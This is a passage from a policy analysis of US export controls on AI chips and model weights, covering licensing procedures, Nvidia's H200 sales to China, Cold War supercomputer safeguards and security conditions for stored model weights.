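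The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce, in return for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS did not change the rule, so the restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that the duty to investigate an unknown stake still applies during the suspension.

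As of early December 2026, a subsidiary is not restricted merely because a listed company owns it. The suspension was unrelated to whether such subsidiaries had become safer customers. It matters less than it seems for advanced chips, because the headquarters test covers Chinese groups whether or not they are listed.

### End use

A respectable company in a friendly country can buy chips for somebody else. Exporters have traditionally relied on the buyer's written statement of what the item is for, which a dishonest buyer can easily falsify. The contract, the size of the order and the buyer's usual business are better evidence of the intended use. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look harder at data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts of power.

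For data centres, the most useful evidence is now the operator's customer checks, which have to cover indirect use. For example, an operator may rent chips to a Dubai start-up that is training a model for a company in Shanghai, and BIS counts that as computing power for the Shanghai company. A chip supplier is unlikely to discover this arrangement if the start-up conceals it from the operator. The use can also change after delivery, when the supplier can no longer refuse the sale.

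This test still applies after a buyer is approved. BIS notes in the July rule that even companies on the UAE list remain subject to its end-use and end-user rules.

### Nationality of staff

The exporter checks nationality when a deal gives people access to technology or source code. Passports and residence permits are easy ways to settle the legal question, but they are much weaker evidence of whether someone will pass the technology on. Someone who is eligible for access can forward a file to a colleague who is not.

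Under the AI Diffusion Rule, access to model weights depended on the employer rather than the employee's nationality. Companies based in top-tier countries could show controlled weights to permanent employees of any nationality. "Permanent" meant employed for at least a year, or working full-time under a long-term contract with a duty of secrecy. A Chinese citizen on the staff of a Paris laboratory could have seen the weights without a licence, but a Polish citizen at a Warsaw laboratory could not, because Poland was outside the top tier. Companies did not have to sort their researchers by passport, but the government had to trust the companies' security.

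Hosted access normally requires no such check, because the user receives only the model's answers. The June 2026 order on two Claude models was an exception because it depended entirely on nationality, which a provider cannot learn from an email address and a payment card.

### Three requests

Take a hospital group in Warsaw that wants 64 H100s to analyse scans. Poland is not among the countries that need a licence, the group has no foreign parent, and its name is on no list. The chips come to

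64 × 15,824 = 1,012,736 TPP,

about a twelfth of the limit for data centres with Chinese customers. The supplier needs no licence. It would need one if it knew that a Chinese company was going to use more than half of the computing power, because BIS reads its 2023 rule as covering that at any size.

The hospital's doctors can also use a hosted model without a licence, according to BIS's long-standing advice to cloud companies. But in June 2026 every foreign user lost access to the two Claude models. The doctors would have lost it too, however trustworthy the hospital was, although the hospital's chips would have kept working.

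Next, consider an Abu Dhabi data-centre operator that is not on the UAE's approved list. It wants 10,000 H100s, mostly for local firms, and plans to rent 700 to a robot maker in Shenzhen. Its supplier needs a licence because of the destination, and BIS presumes approval. The 700 chips amount to 11,076,800 TPP, just under the limit for Chinese customers. But the operator also has a Dubai tenant that will use 100 chips to train a model for the same robot maker. That makes

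800 × 15,824 = 12,659,200 TPP,

and a second licence requirement now applies, with case-by-case review. Getting onto the approved list would remove the requirement based on destination but not this one. The operator could instead cut the total to 750 chips. If the robot maker used them only to rank products in an online shop, it could have all 800 once the supplier had filed a report, but a chatbot for the shop's customers would end that exemption because it generates text.

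The same operator could resell hosted access to an American model that runs in Virginia. No chips would leave the United States, so neither requirement would apply, even if the robot maker were the operator's largest customer. If the model ran on the operator's own servers in Abu Dhabi, the computing power the robot maker used might count towards the limit.

A shipping company in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai has the hardest time buying chips. Its supplier needs a licence because of both the destination and the parent, and the parent matters more. BIS presumes denial for powerful chips such as the B200. The company might do better to ask for H200s, which qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy.

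The company needs a licence to buy even one H200, but it could rent 100 of them in a large Malaysian data centre without a licence, provided that the centre's other Chinese customers did not push the total over the limit.

An American provider could also sell the company hosted access from Virginia without a licence, unless it knew of a prohibited weapons use or had received a letter from BIS. This would hold even if the Shanghai parent were on the Entity List, because BIS has advised that hosted use is a service and not an export of the model. Sending the company a copy of unpublished weights would be an export. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the parent's listing would not restrict that export, but if the rule returns in January, the provider may need a licence. Some AI companies already refuse such customers under ownership rules of their own.

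## Reviewing the application and weighing the decision

A supplier that needs a licence files an application through BIS's online system, describing the item, the quantity, the parties and the end use. Other departments help decide the harder cases because BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes trade.

### From filing to decision

The procedure dates from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). BIS has nine days to check the application, ask for missing information and refer it to the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them. If a department does not answer in time, it is treated as having no objection.

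If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair listens to them and decides alone. The Commerce Secretary appoints the chair. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank vote, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The time limits add up to exactly 90 days:

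| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the board | 5 | 74 |
| Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

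No department has a veto like the one each member of CoCom had. The Pentagon can overrule Commerce only by winning a vote or persuading the President.

An application can lawfully take longer than 90 days, because the limit excludes time officials spend waiting for the applicant's answers, checking the buyer abroad or seeking assurances from the buyer's government. The order also gives applicants no right to enforce the deadlines in court. Congress said in ECRA that a licence should generally take 30 days, but only as a non-binding "sense of Congress".

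The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve an application in full, approve a smaller quantity, attach conditions, deny it, or return it without action, for example because the sale needs no licence. Officials mostly judge the buyer from documents. According to the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS made 54 checks on foreign parties before shipment that year, or about one for every 560 applications.

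### Volume, approval rates and delays

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average. Its annual report gives no overall approval rate. The latest published rate is for fiscal year 2023, when BIS approved 85 per cent of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Marine Link reports that BIS denied only 2 per cent. It presumably returned most of the rest. Refusals were about as rare in CoCom.

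BIS is less likely to approve applications involving restricted companies, especially high-value applications. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that from 2018 to 2023 BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, or 67 per cent, but these made up 38 per cent of the applications' total value. BIS has since become much stricter, and says it granted 16 new licences for companies on the list in the last three quarters of 2025.

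By BIS's figures, the average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal year 2023 to 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the second Trump administration. Exporters describe much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, July 2026) found that 31 per cent of companies had applications pending for one to two years.

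Each survey had only 31 respondents, and CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer. Zheng's survey was for the US-China Business Council, which represents companies that want to sell to China. But BIS's average is also flawed, because it covers only processed applications. An application that waits 18 months for a decision does not affect the figure until BIS finishes with it.

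Part of the delay began soon after the administration took office in January 2025, when licensing officers were told to stop processing applications. The pause lasted months. Transport Topics reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, then insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, although the bureau handles more than a hundred a day. The unit that handles applications lost nearly a fifth of its staff. A person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. Those would explain why BIS processed fewer applications, but a fall in applications should have shortened the wait for each.

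Unclear policy is probably the larger cause of delay for sales to China. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS study, told WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) that the bureau's leaders were unsure whether to hold technology back or promote American sales. Several firms in the CSIS survey said applications for China had stopped at the final stage while officials waited for guidance. Hiring more officers would not solve this. A White House spokesman defended the closer scrutiny as an end to "rubberstamping". But when BIS holds an application, the applicant loses the sale without getting the reasons a denial would have to include.

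These delays affect even AI companies that export no chips. A third of the companies in Zheng's survey reported delays in deemed-export licences for foreign staff.

The same process could handle a few dozen transfers of model weights a year, but not individual licences for hosted access, because a large AI provider may gain more foreign users in a week than the number of applications BIS processes in a year.

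### What officials weigh

Reviewers usually consider first how the item would help a rival's armed forces. This is hard to judge for AI chips, since the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a tool for breaking into networks. In its November 2026 rule, BIS cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of advanced models. A trustworthy buyer makes diversion less likely, but that does little to address a government's fears about the buyer's own lawful work.

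Foreign availability weakens the case for refusing a licence. If the buyer can get a similar product elsewhere, a refusal prevents less harm and sends the sale to a competitor. In Zheng's survey, 82 per cent of companies said that their pending applications covered items with comparable foreign alternatives, though they made that judgement themselves and had an interest in the answer. More than a third also reported that delays had caused losses of tens of millions of dollars or more.

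Sales can give the supplier's government influence, because a buyer that relies on American products has something to lose in a dispute. The buyer's government can also put pressure on the supplier's country. More than a quarter of Zheng's respondents reported retaliation by China in their sector, including over approvals for rare earth minerals.

Officials also have to consider allies, who may ask why they should refuse sales to China that Washington allows. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American reversals on chips have made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

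#### The case for approval

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software find it hard to switch, so continued sales could keep them dependent on American technology. Kessler made a related argument in January 2026, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

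Zheng adds that lost sales leave American companies with less profit to spend on research. This argument is weak for Nvidia at recent volumes. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Nvidia also has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. The argument is stronger for a smaller company that depends on Chinese customers.

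The American AI Exports Program applies the argument about dependence to the rest of the world. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for particular countries, and the government offers help with financing and diplomacy for the packages it selects. The accompanying AI Action Plan, which Miller & Chevalier quote, calls for exporting the full range of American AI "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

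Selection for the program does not replace a licence, but it gives officials a reason to approve sales to a country such as Indonesia, which might otherwise build its public services on Chinese models. It gives them much less reason to approve sales to China, the country the alliance is meant to compete with.

#### The case for denial

Supporters of denial mainly want to preserve the American lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the chip controls, traces the argument to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and to Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Amodei wanted to limit autocracies' access to chips so that democracies would stay ahead. Clark said in May 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as many chips as it wanted. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial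 interest in denial, just as Nvidia has one in approval.

The Cairo Review replies that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, and that the controls make conflict more likely. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a government can use a model built by a civilian company. The second depends on how Beijing reacts, which an official reviewing one shipment can hardly predict.

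The other main reason for denial is that many transfers, especially those of know-how and model weights, are irreversible. A government can reverse a refusal later, but it cannot get the technology back after a mistaken approval. Doubt is therefore a reason to wait, unless waiting would lose the customer for good.

### A simple calculation

These considerations fit into a rough rule. Approve the sale if

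benefit > probability of diversion × harm × share of the harm that substitutes would not cause anyway.

The benefit includes profits, influence and the value to an alliance. The last term accounts for foreign availability, and is 1 if the buyer has no substitute and 0 if the buyer could do the same damage with another supplier's product.

Take an invented case in which the benefit is 10, the probability of diversion is 0.1, the harm is 200 and the share is 0.6. The expected harm is

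0.1 × 200 × 0.6 = 12,

which is more than 10, so the government should deny the licence. Now suppose it could attach conditions, such as inspections, that cost 1 and halve the probability. The benefit falls to 9 and the expected harm to

0.05 × 200 × 0.6 = 6,

so it should approve. The conditions would be worth having even if they worked less well. They only need to bring the probability below 9 ÷ 120 = 0.075, a reduction of a quarter.

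Nobody knows the numbers that go into this calculation. If officials can say only that the probability of diversion lies between 0.02 and 0.3, the expected harm in the first example lies between 2.4 and 36, and the rule supports either decision. Departments will also disagree about the harm. If Commerce puts it at 100 and the Pentagon at 400, they get expected harms of 6 and 24 at the same probability of diversion. The calculation cannot resolve that difference, so the departments decide by vote.

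The rule also treats each sale separately. If officials received ten applications like the one with conditions, each with a benefit of 9 and an expected harm of 6, they would approve them all, for a total benefit of 90 and an expected harm of 60. But if the ten shipments together let the buyer train a model that none would have allowed alone, and this adds 50 to the expected harm, the total harm is 110. That exceeds the benefit, so the government should have stopped approving sales earlier. The rule misses the effect of precedent too. Once BIS has approved a sale to one Chinese internet company, its competitors will ask for the same terms, and exporters in allied countries will press their governments for similar approvals.

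For transfers that last, officials need to count the risk over the whole period. Suppose a partner holds a copy of a model's weights and the chance of theft is 3 per cent a year. Over five years it is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14,

which, with the same harm and share as before, gives an expected harm of about 17. A supplier of hosted access that became worried could stop after one year, when the figure would be 3.6. This overstates the difference somewhat, because old weights lose value.

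For sales to a rival's own companies, "diversion" is too narrow a term, because the buyer may do exactly what the licence allows and still strengthen the rival. In these cases, the probability should cover any harmful use, whether or not it breaks the licence.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the American export limits of 2023. It is much weaker than the company's best chips at training models but good at running them. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. ECRA forbids fees in connection with licence applications, so the arrangement was legally doubtful. It also had little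 effect, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in exchange for a 25 per cent share. This time the government collected its share as a tariff. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could tax them as imports. The government can then avoid calling the payment a licence fee, though the effect on an exporter is much the same.

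#### The January 2026 policy

Under BIS's January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, AMD's MI325X barely qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, and Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even sales of the H200.

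Applicants must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount American customers have received. An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users out. If it rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to pass weights trained on them to users not named in the application. These licences therefore give BIS some control over Chinese model weights, although weights are no longer on its control list.

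#### What BIS approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results on 19 November 2026. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent got all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000.

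If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP. That is nearly 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let Poland buy in three years, before any increase for formal assurances. Reviewers who assess the 21 applications one by one can miss a total this large, though the cap of half the American sales limits it.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, told reporters it was "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) adds that he questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. His criticism needs a correction on timing, because only Tencent, with 17 per cent of the chips, was on the Pentagon's list throughout. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD in February, then withdrew them,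 and listed them again in June, after the approvals. Still, Commerce knew from February that the Pentagon was suspicious of all four companies.

These approvals were also unusually fast. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster while other exporters waited. Nvidia says its review lasted more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

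#### What reached China

Few of the approved chips were delivered at first, and Beijing was the main obstacle. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China approved imports case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

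Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing's permission (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Most were probably not part of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter, since that would mean a price of about $4,000 each, whereas a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China's unofficial market.

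That price suggests that Chinese chips were still a poor substitute for at least some buyers, which weakens the argument from foreign availability. Beijing's behaviour also complicates the argument about dependence. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to train models on a limited number of H200s but to prefer Chinese chips for running them. China would then get American help with training, the work that worries Washington most, while its own chip makers kept the larger market. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, recalls that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said within days of the December 2025 announcement that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy.

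Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It gave no reason, but the announcement came a day after BIS issued its rule on remote access and a week after Huang's departure. Huang left after reports of an affair with a woman under investigation over possible chip smuggling. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, later told CNBC that Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200 anywhere. The decision may therefore reflect the chip's age as well as politics.

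American policy has not changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and BIS still cites the January rule as the basis for its decisions. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the American limits. At list price, the order is worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

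## Setting conditions on an approval

Officials who have doubts about a buyer can approve the sale with conditions instead of refusing it. They may limit who uses the item and for what, or reserve the right to inspect it. Most of the conditions the United States now puts on AI chips are ones it first tried on supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Supercomputers and the Cray sale to India

In the mid-1980s, only American and Japanese companies made supercomputers. American officials wanted to stop the Soviet bloc from using them to design nuclear weapons or hunt submarines. An embargo on shipments was not enough, because visiting scientists could still use the machines at Western universities. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, records that scientists from countries under CoCom's embargo had spent hundreds of hours on supercomputers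 in the United States. Washington and Tokyo therefore agreed to sell the machines abroad only if the buyer barred nationals of embargoed countries from using them.

The United States had not yet applied this rule at home. By August 1985 Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications because of it, and the State Department feared that the agreement would not last unless Washington did something similar. American agencies accepted most of the proposed security guidelines for computer centres, but not the one on remote terminals. The National Science Foundation, which was funding four new university centres, said there were too many terminals to secure.

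India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker machines took more than 150 hours. US officials worried that India would use it for weapons research, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that these conditions infringed its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the American negotiators had reportedly dropped both demands.

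The United States did not approve the two-processor Cray XMP-24 that India had asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that in October 1987 India settled for the single-processor XMP-14, at a price of $20 million. A minister told India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the smaller machine met the country's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one. India therefore got less computing power but the same technology. The two governments agreed to consult regularly so that later American sales would keep pace with technical progress.

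The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that it stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. If so, India had accepted a good deal of supervision despite its earlier objections. The limits on users had some effect. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites Indian press reports that the centre turned away engineers who wanted to do urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray itself pointed to these reports in trying to show that it could safely sell India another machine.

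That second machine was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built it, but American officials argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By then the Indian government had spent $10 million, about the price of the Cray, on developing its own supercomputer, PARAM, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. The latest model cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, though much weaker than the best Crays. By March 1993 it had 14 buyers, including two research institutes in Russia. India's atomic research centre and a defence laboratory also built machines for the work that the American conditions ruled out.

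Gary Milhollin, who ran a non-proliferation group in Washington, said the policy was vindicated because it had forced India to build its own supercomputer. A Cray official, judging the policy by its commercial effects, complained that the government had created a competitor. The restrictions probably delayed India's weapons scientists by a few years, but after that they had fast computers that no foreign government could inspect. The commercial damage was also temporary. Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* reports that PARAM's makers later competed with Cray to supply the weather centre's next machine. The centre, NCMRWF, acquired another Cray in 2001.

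### What a safeguard plan required

In June 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to require strict safeguards on supercomputers for countries that raised security or proliferation concerns, and to consult each other before each such sale (White House (1991) announced the terms). The buyer accepted the safeguards by signing a security safeguard plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard version from the 2000s. The buyer promised to:

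- use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved
- get permission before reselling, moving or upgrading it
- monitor it round the clock and keep usage logs for at least two years
- inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence
- let American officials inspect the site, the programs and the logs at short notice

The buyer's own security staff did most of the daily monitoring, and they had little reason to report their employer. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) describes a stricter arrangement that put the manufacturer in charge. American technicians ran the computer in a separate, secure facility, and the buyer received only the results. This is very close to hosted access, except that the machine was in the buyer's country.

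The standard plan also banned remote "computational access" without BIS's permission. It defined this as the ability to create, load or execute a program. A bank clerk who entered transactions into an approved program did not have such access. Someone who sends questions to a hosted AI model resembles the clerk, but many models now write and run programs on request, which gives the user the ability that the plan restricted.

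### Checks after delivery

From November 1997 American law required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country such as China or India. In 1999 GAO reported how many checks the department had completed on the first year's exports:

| Country | Computers exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
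| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Citing its sovereignty, China refused checks on the 105 computers shipped before June 1998, when the two governments reached an arrangement on inspections. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificates that the arrangement called for. The United States was partly responsible for this, because the Commerce Department did not require exporters to obtain the certificates until February 1999.

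Commerce told Congress that all 104 checks were favourable. A favourable check meant only that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its licence or exemption. An unfinished check had found two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. Inspectors could read a serial number and ask who had remote access, but they could not easily tell what the computer had calculated the month before.

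A buyer's incentive to obey the conditions depends on the chance of an inspection. Suppose future American supplies are worth 100 to a buyer, who will lose them all if caught cheating, and inspections always detect cheating. Commerce checked 103 of 199 computers outside China, so the expected loss from cheating there was about 52. In China it was about 0.5, so compliance depended almost entirely on the buyer's good faith.

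### Approved data centres

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let approved data-centre companies, called validated end users, receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that both the owner and the operator of a data centre needed approval. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a status that covered most of the world. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies from middle-tier countries could get approval for one country at a time, if that country's government had reached an arrangement with Washington.

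The full text, which AGORA reproduces, set much more demanding conditions for these companies than a safeguard plan had set for a supercomputer's buyer. They had to count their chips at each site twice a year, including any they had lost, damaged or resold. They could not have ties to the military of China or any other country under a US arms embargo, and they had to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. BIS could audit their records and buildings.

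Companies from the middle tier also had to give BIS lists of their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. In the rule, BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. BIS could repeat this test every hour without sending an inspector, but the test would not show who was using the chip.

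### The licences for G42 and Humain

The Trump administration dropped that scheme and negotiated with individual buyers instead. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, a state-backed company in the UAE, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. If each counts as one B300, that is

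35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP,

or about 2.4 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole of either country over three years, before any increase for formal assurances. Commerce required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, and said that BIS was still discussing them with the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the conditions are strict, or whether the companies meet them.

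G42 and its cloud company Core42 no longer need licences for advanced chips, because they are the two Emirati firms on BIS's approved list of July 2026. Humain still needs a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist, says in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) that closer defence ties and a clearer compliance record help to explain the difference. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities against smuggling networks, and it is unclear whether Humain has anything similar. Commerce also cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), so the exemption was not purely a reward for accepting supervision.

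This status lapses in April 2027 unless the two companies become American or BIS renews it. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to an American company, which it has reportedly discussed. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

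Unlike the safeguard plan, which restricted what India did with one computer, this clause would change who owns the UAE's leading AI company. The UAE wanted G42 to be a national company that could compete with American and Chinese ones, and the clause would defeat much of that aim.

### Conditions on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also set security conditions for data centres that stored controlled model weights. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the site every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on constant patrol or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes.

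One requirement dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still copy the weights out within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-tested interface. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. It fills 8 × 10^11 bytes, and six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, so the limit is

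(8 × 10^11) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 51,000 bytes per second.

A home internet connection is many times faster. A popular chatbot also sends more text than this, so nearly every commercial service would have needed the restricted interface.

#### How much security is enough

The usual reference for this question is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should withstand:

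1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who pick easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that any company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Companies' own targets have been lower. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed below RAND's fourth level, seeking to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that singled it out.

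A foreign partner will rarely protect weights better than the company that made them, and every extra site gives thieves another target. If the chance of theft is 3 per cent a year at each of two sites, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights from at least one is

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9 per cent a year.

The security level a license should require depends on how far the model is ahead of what a rival can already get. Weights no better than those of a published Chinese model need little protection. If the model is far better at breaking into networks, the likely thief is a state, and few partners could provide security at the fourth level.

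### Exported weights, sealed facilities and hosted access

A supplier can also reduce the risk by delivering the model through a sealed facility, where the weights run in the partner's country on machines that only the supplier can unlock.

| | Exported weights | Sealed facility abroad | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can monitor | Only what the partner reports or lets inspectors see | Access to the machines and, if the contract allows, prompts and answers | Accounts, prompts and answers |
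| What it can revoke | Updates and support, but not the copy | The keys and the working copy, if the people at the site cooperate | All further use, at once |
| What a theft at the partner's end would cost | The whole model, for good | The whole model, if the thief gets decrypted weights | Saved answers and misuse of the account until the supplier closes it |
| What the partner gains in independence | It can run and change the model without asking anyone | Its data stay in the country, but the supplier can still stop the service | Very little, because the supplier or its government can end the service |

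Every step that reduces the supplier's risk makes the partner more dependent on the supplier. The AI Diffusion Rule treated stored weights as riskier than hosted access. It put heavy conditions on stored weights but did not stop approved data centres from offering hosted access to models. It would restrict that access only if the United States adopted equal restrictions at home.

The sealed facility seems the best compromise for most allied governments' sensitive work, such as analysing medical records or intelligence. But the building may come under attack. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. A supplier can survive losing one copy of its model because it has others, but it would be harder to establish whether anyone had taken a storage drive from the damaged building.

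### Why partners resist, and what they can ask in return

A partner that accepts inspections also exposes its own secrets. A log of a ministry's prompts might show what its officials are worried about, and an American company that keeps one may have to hand it to the American government. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. India objected on similar grounds in 1986 and China did in 1998, and both got the American demands reduced or delayed.

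Conditions also lose force after delivery, since the supplier can no longer refuse the sale, though it can still withhold whatever the buyer needs next. India signed its contract for the Cray supercomputer in May 1988 and another for software and maintenance the same day, as a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988). A supercomputer eventually stops working without spare parts, so the Americans kept some influence for years. Model weights need no spare parts, so the supplier's remaining influence comes from the next version of the model and lasts only as long as the partner cannot get an equally good one elsewhere.

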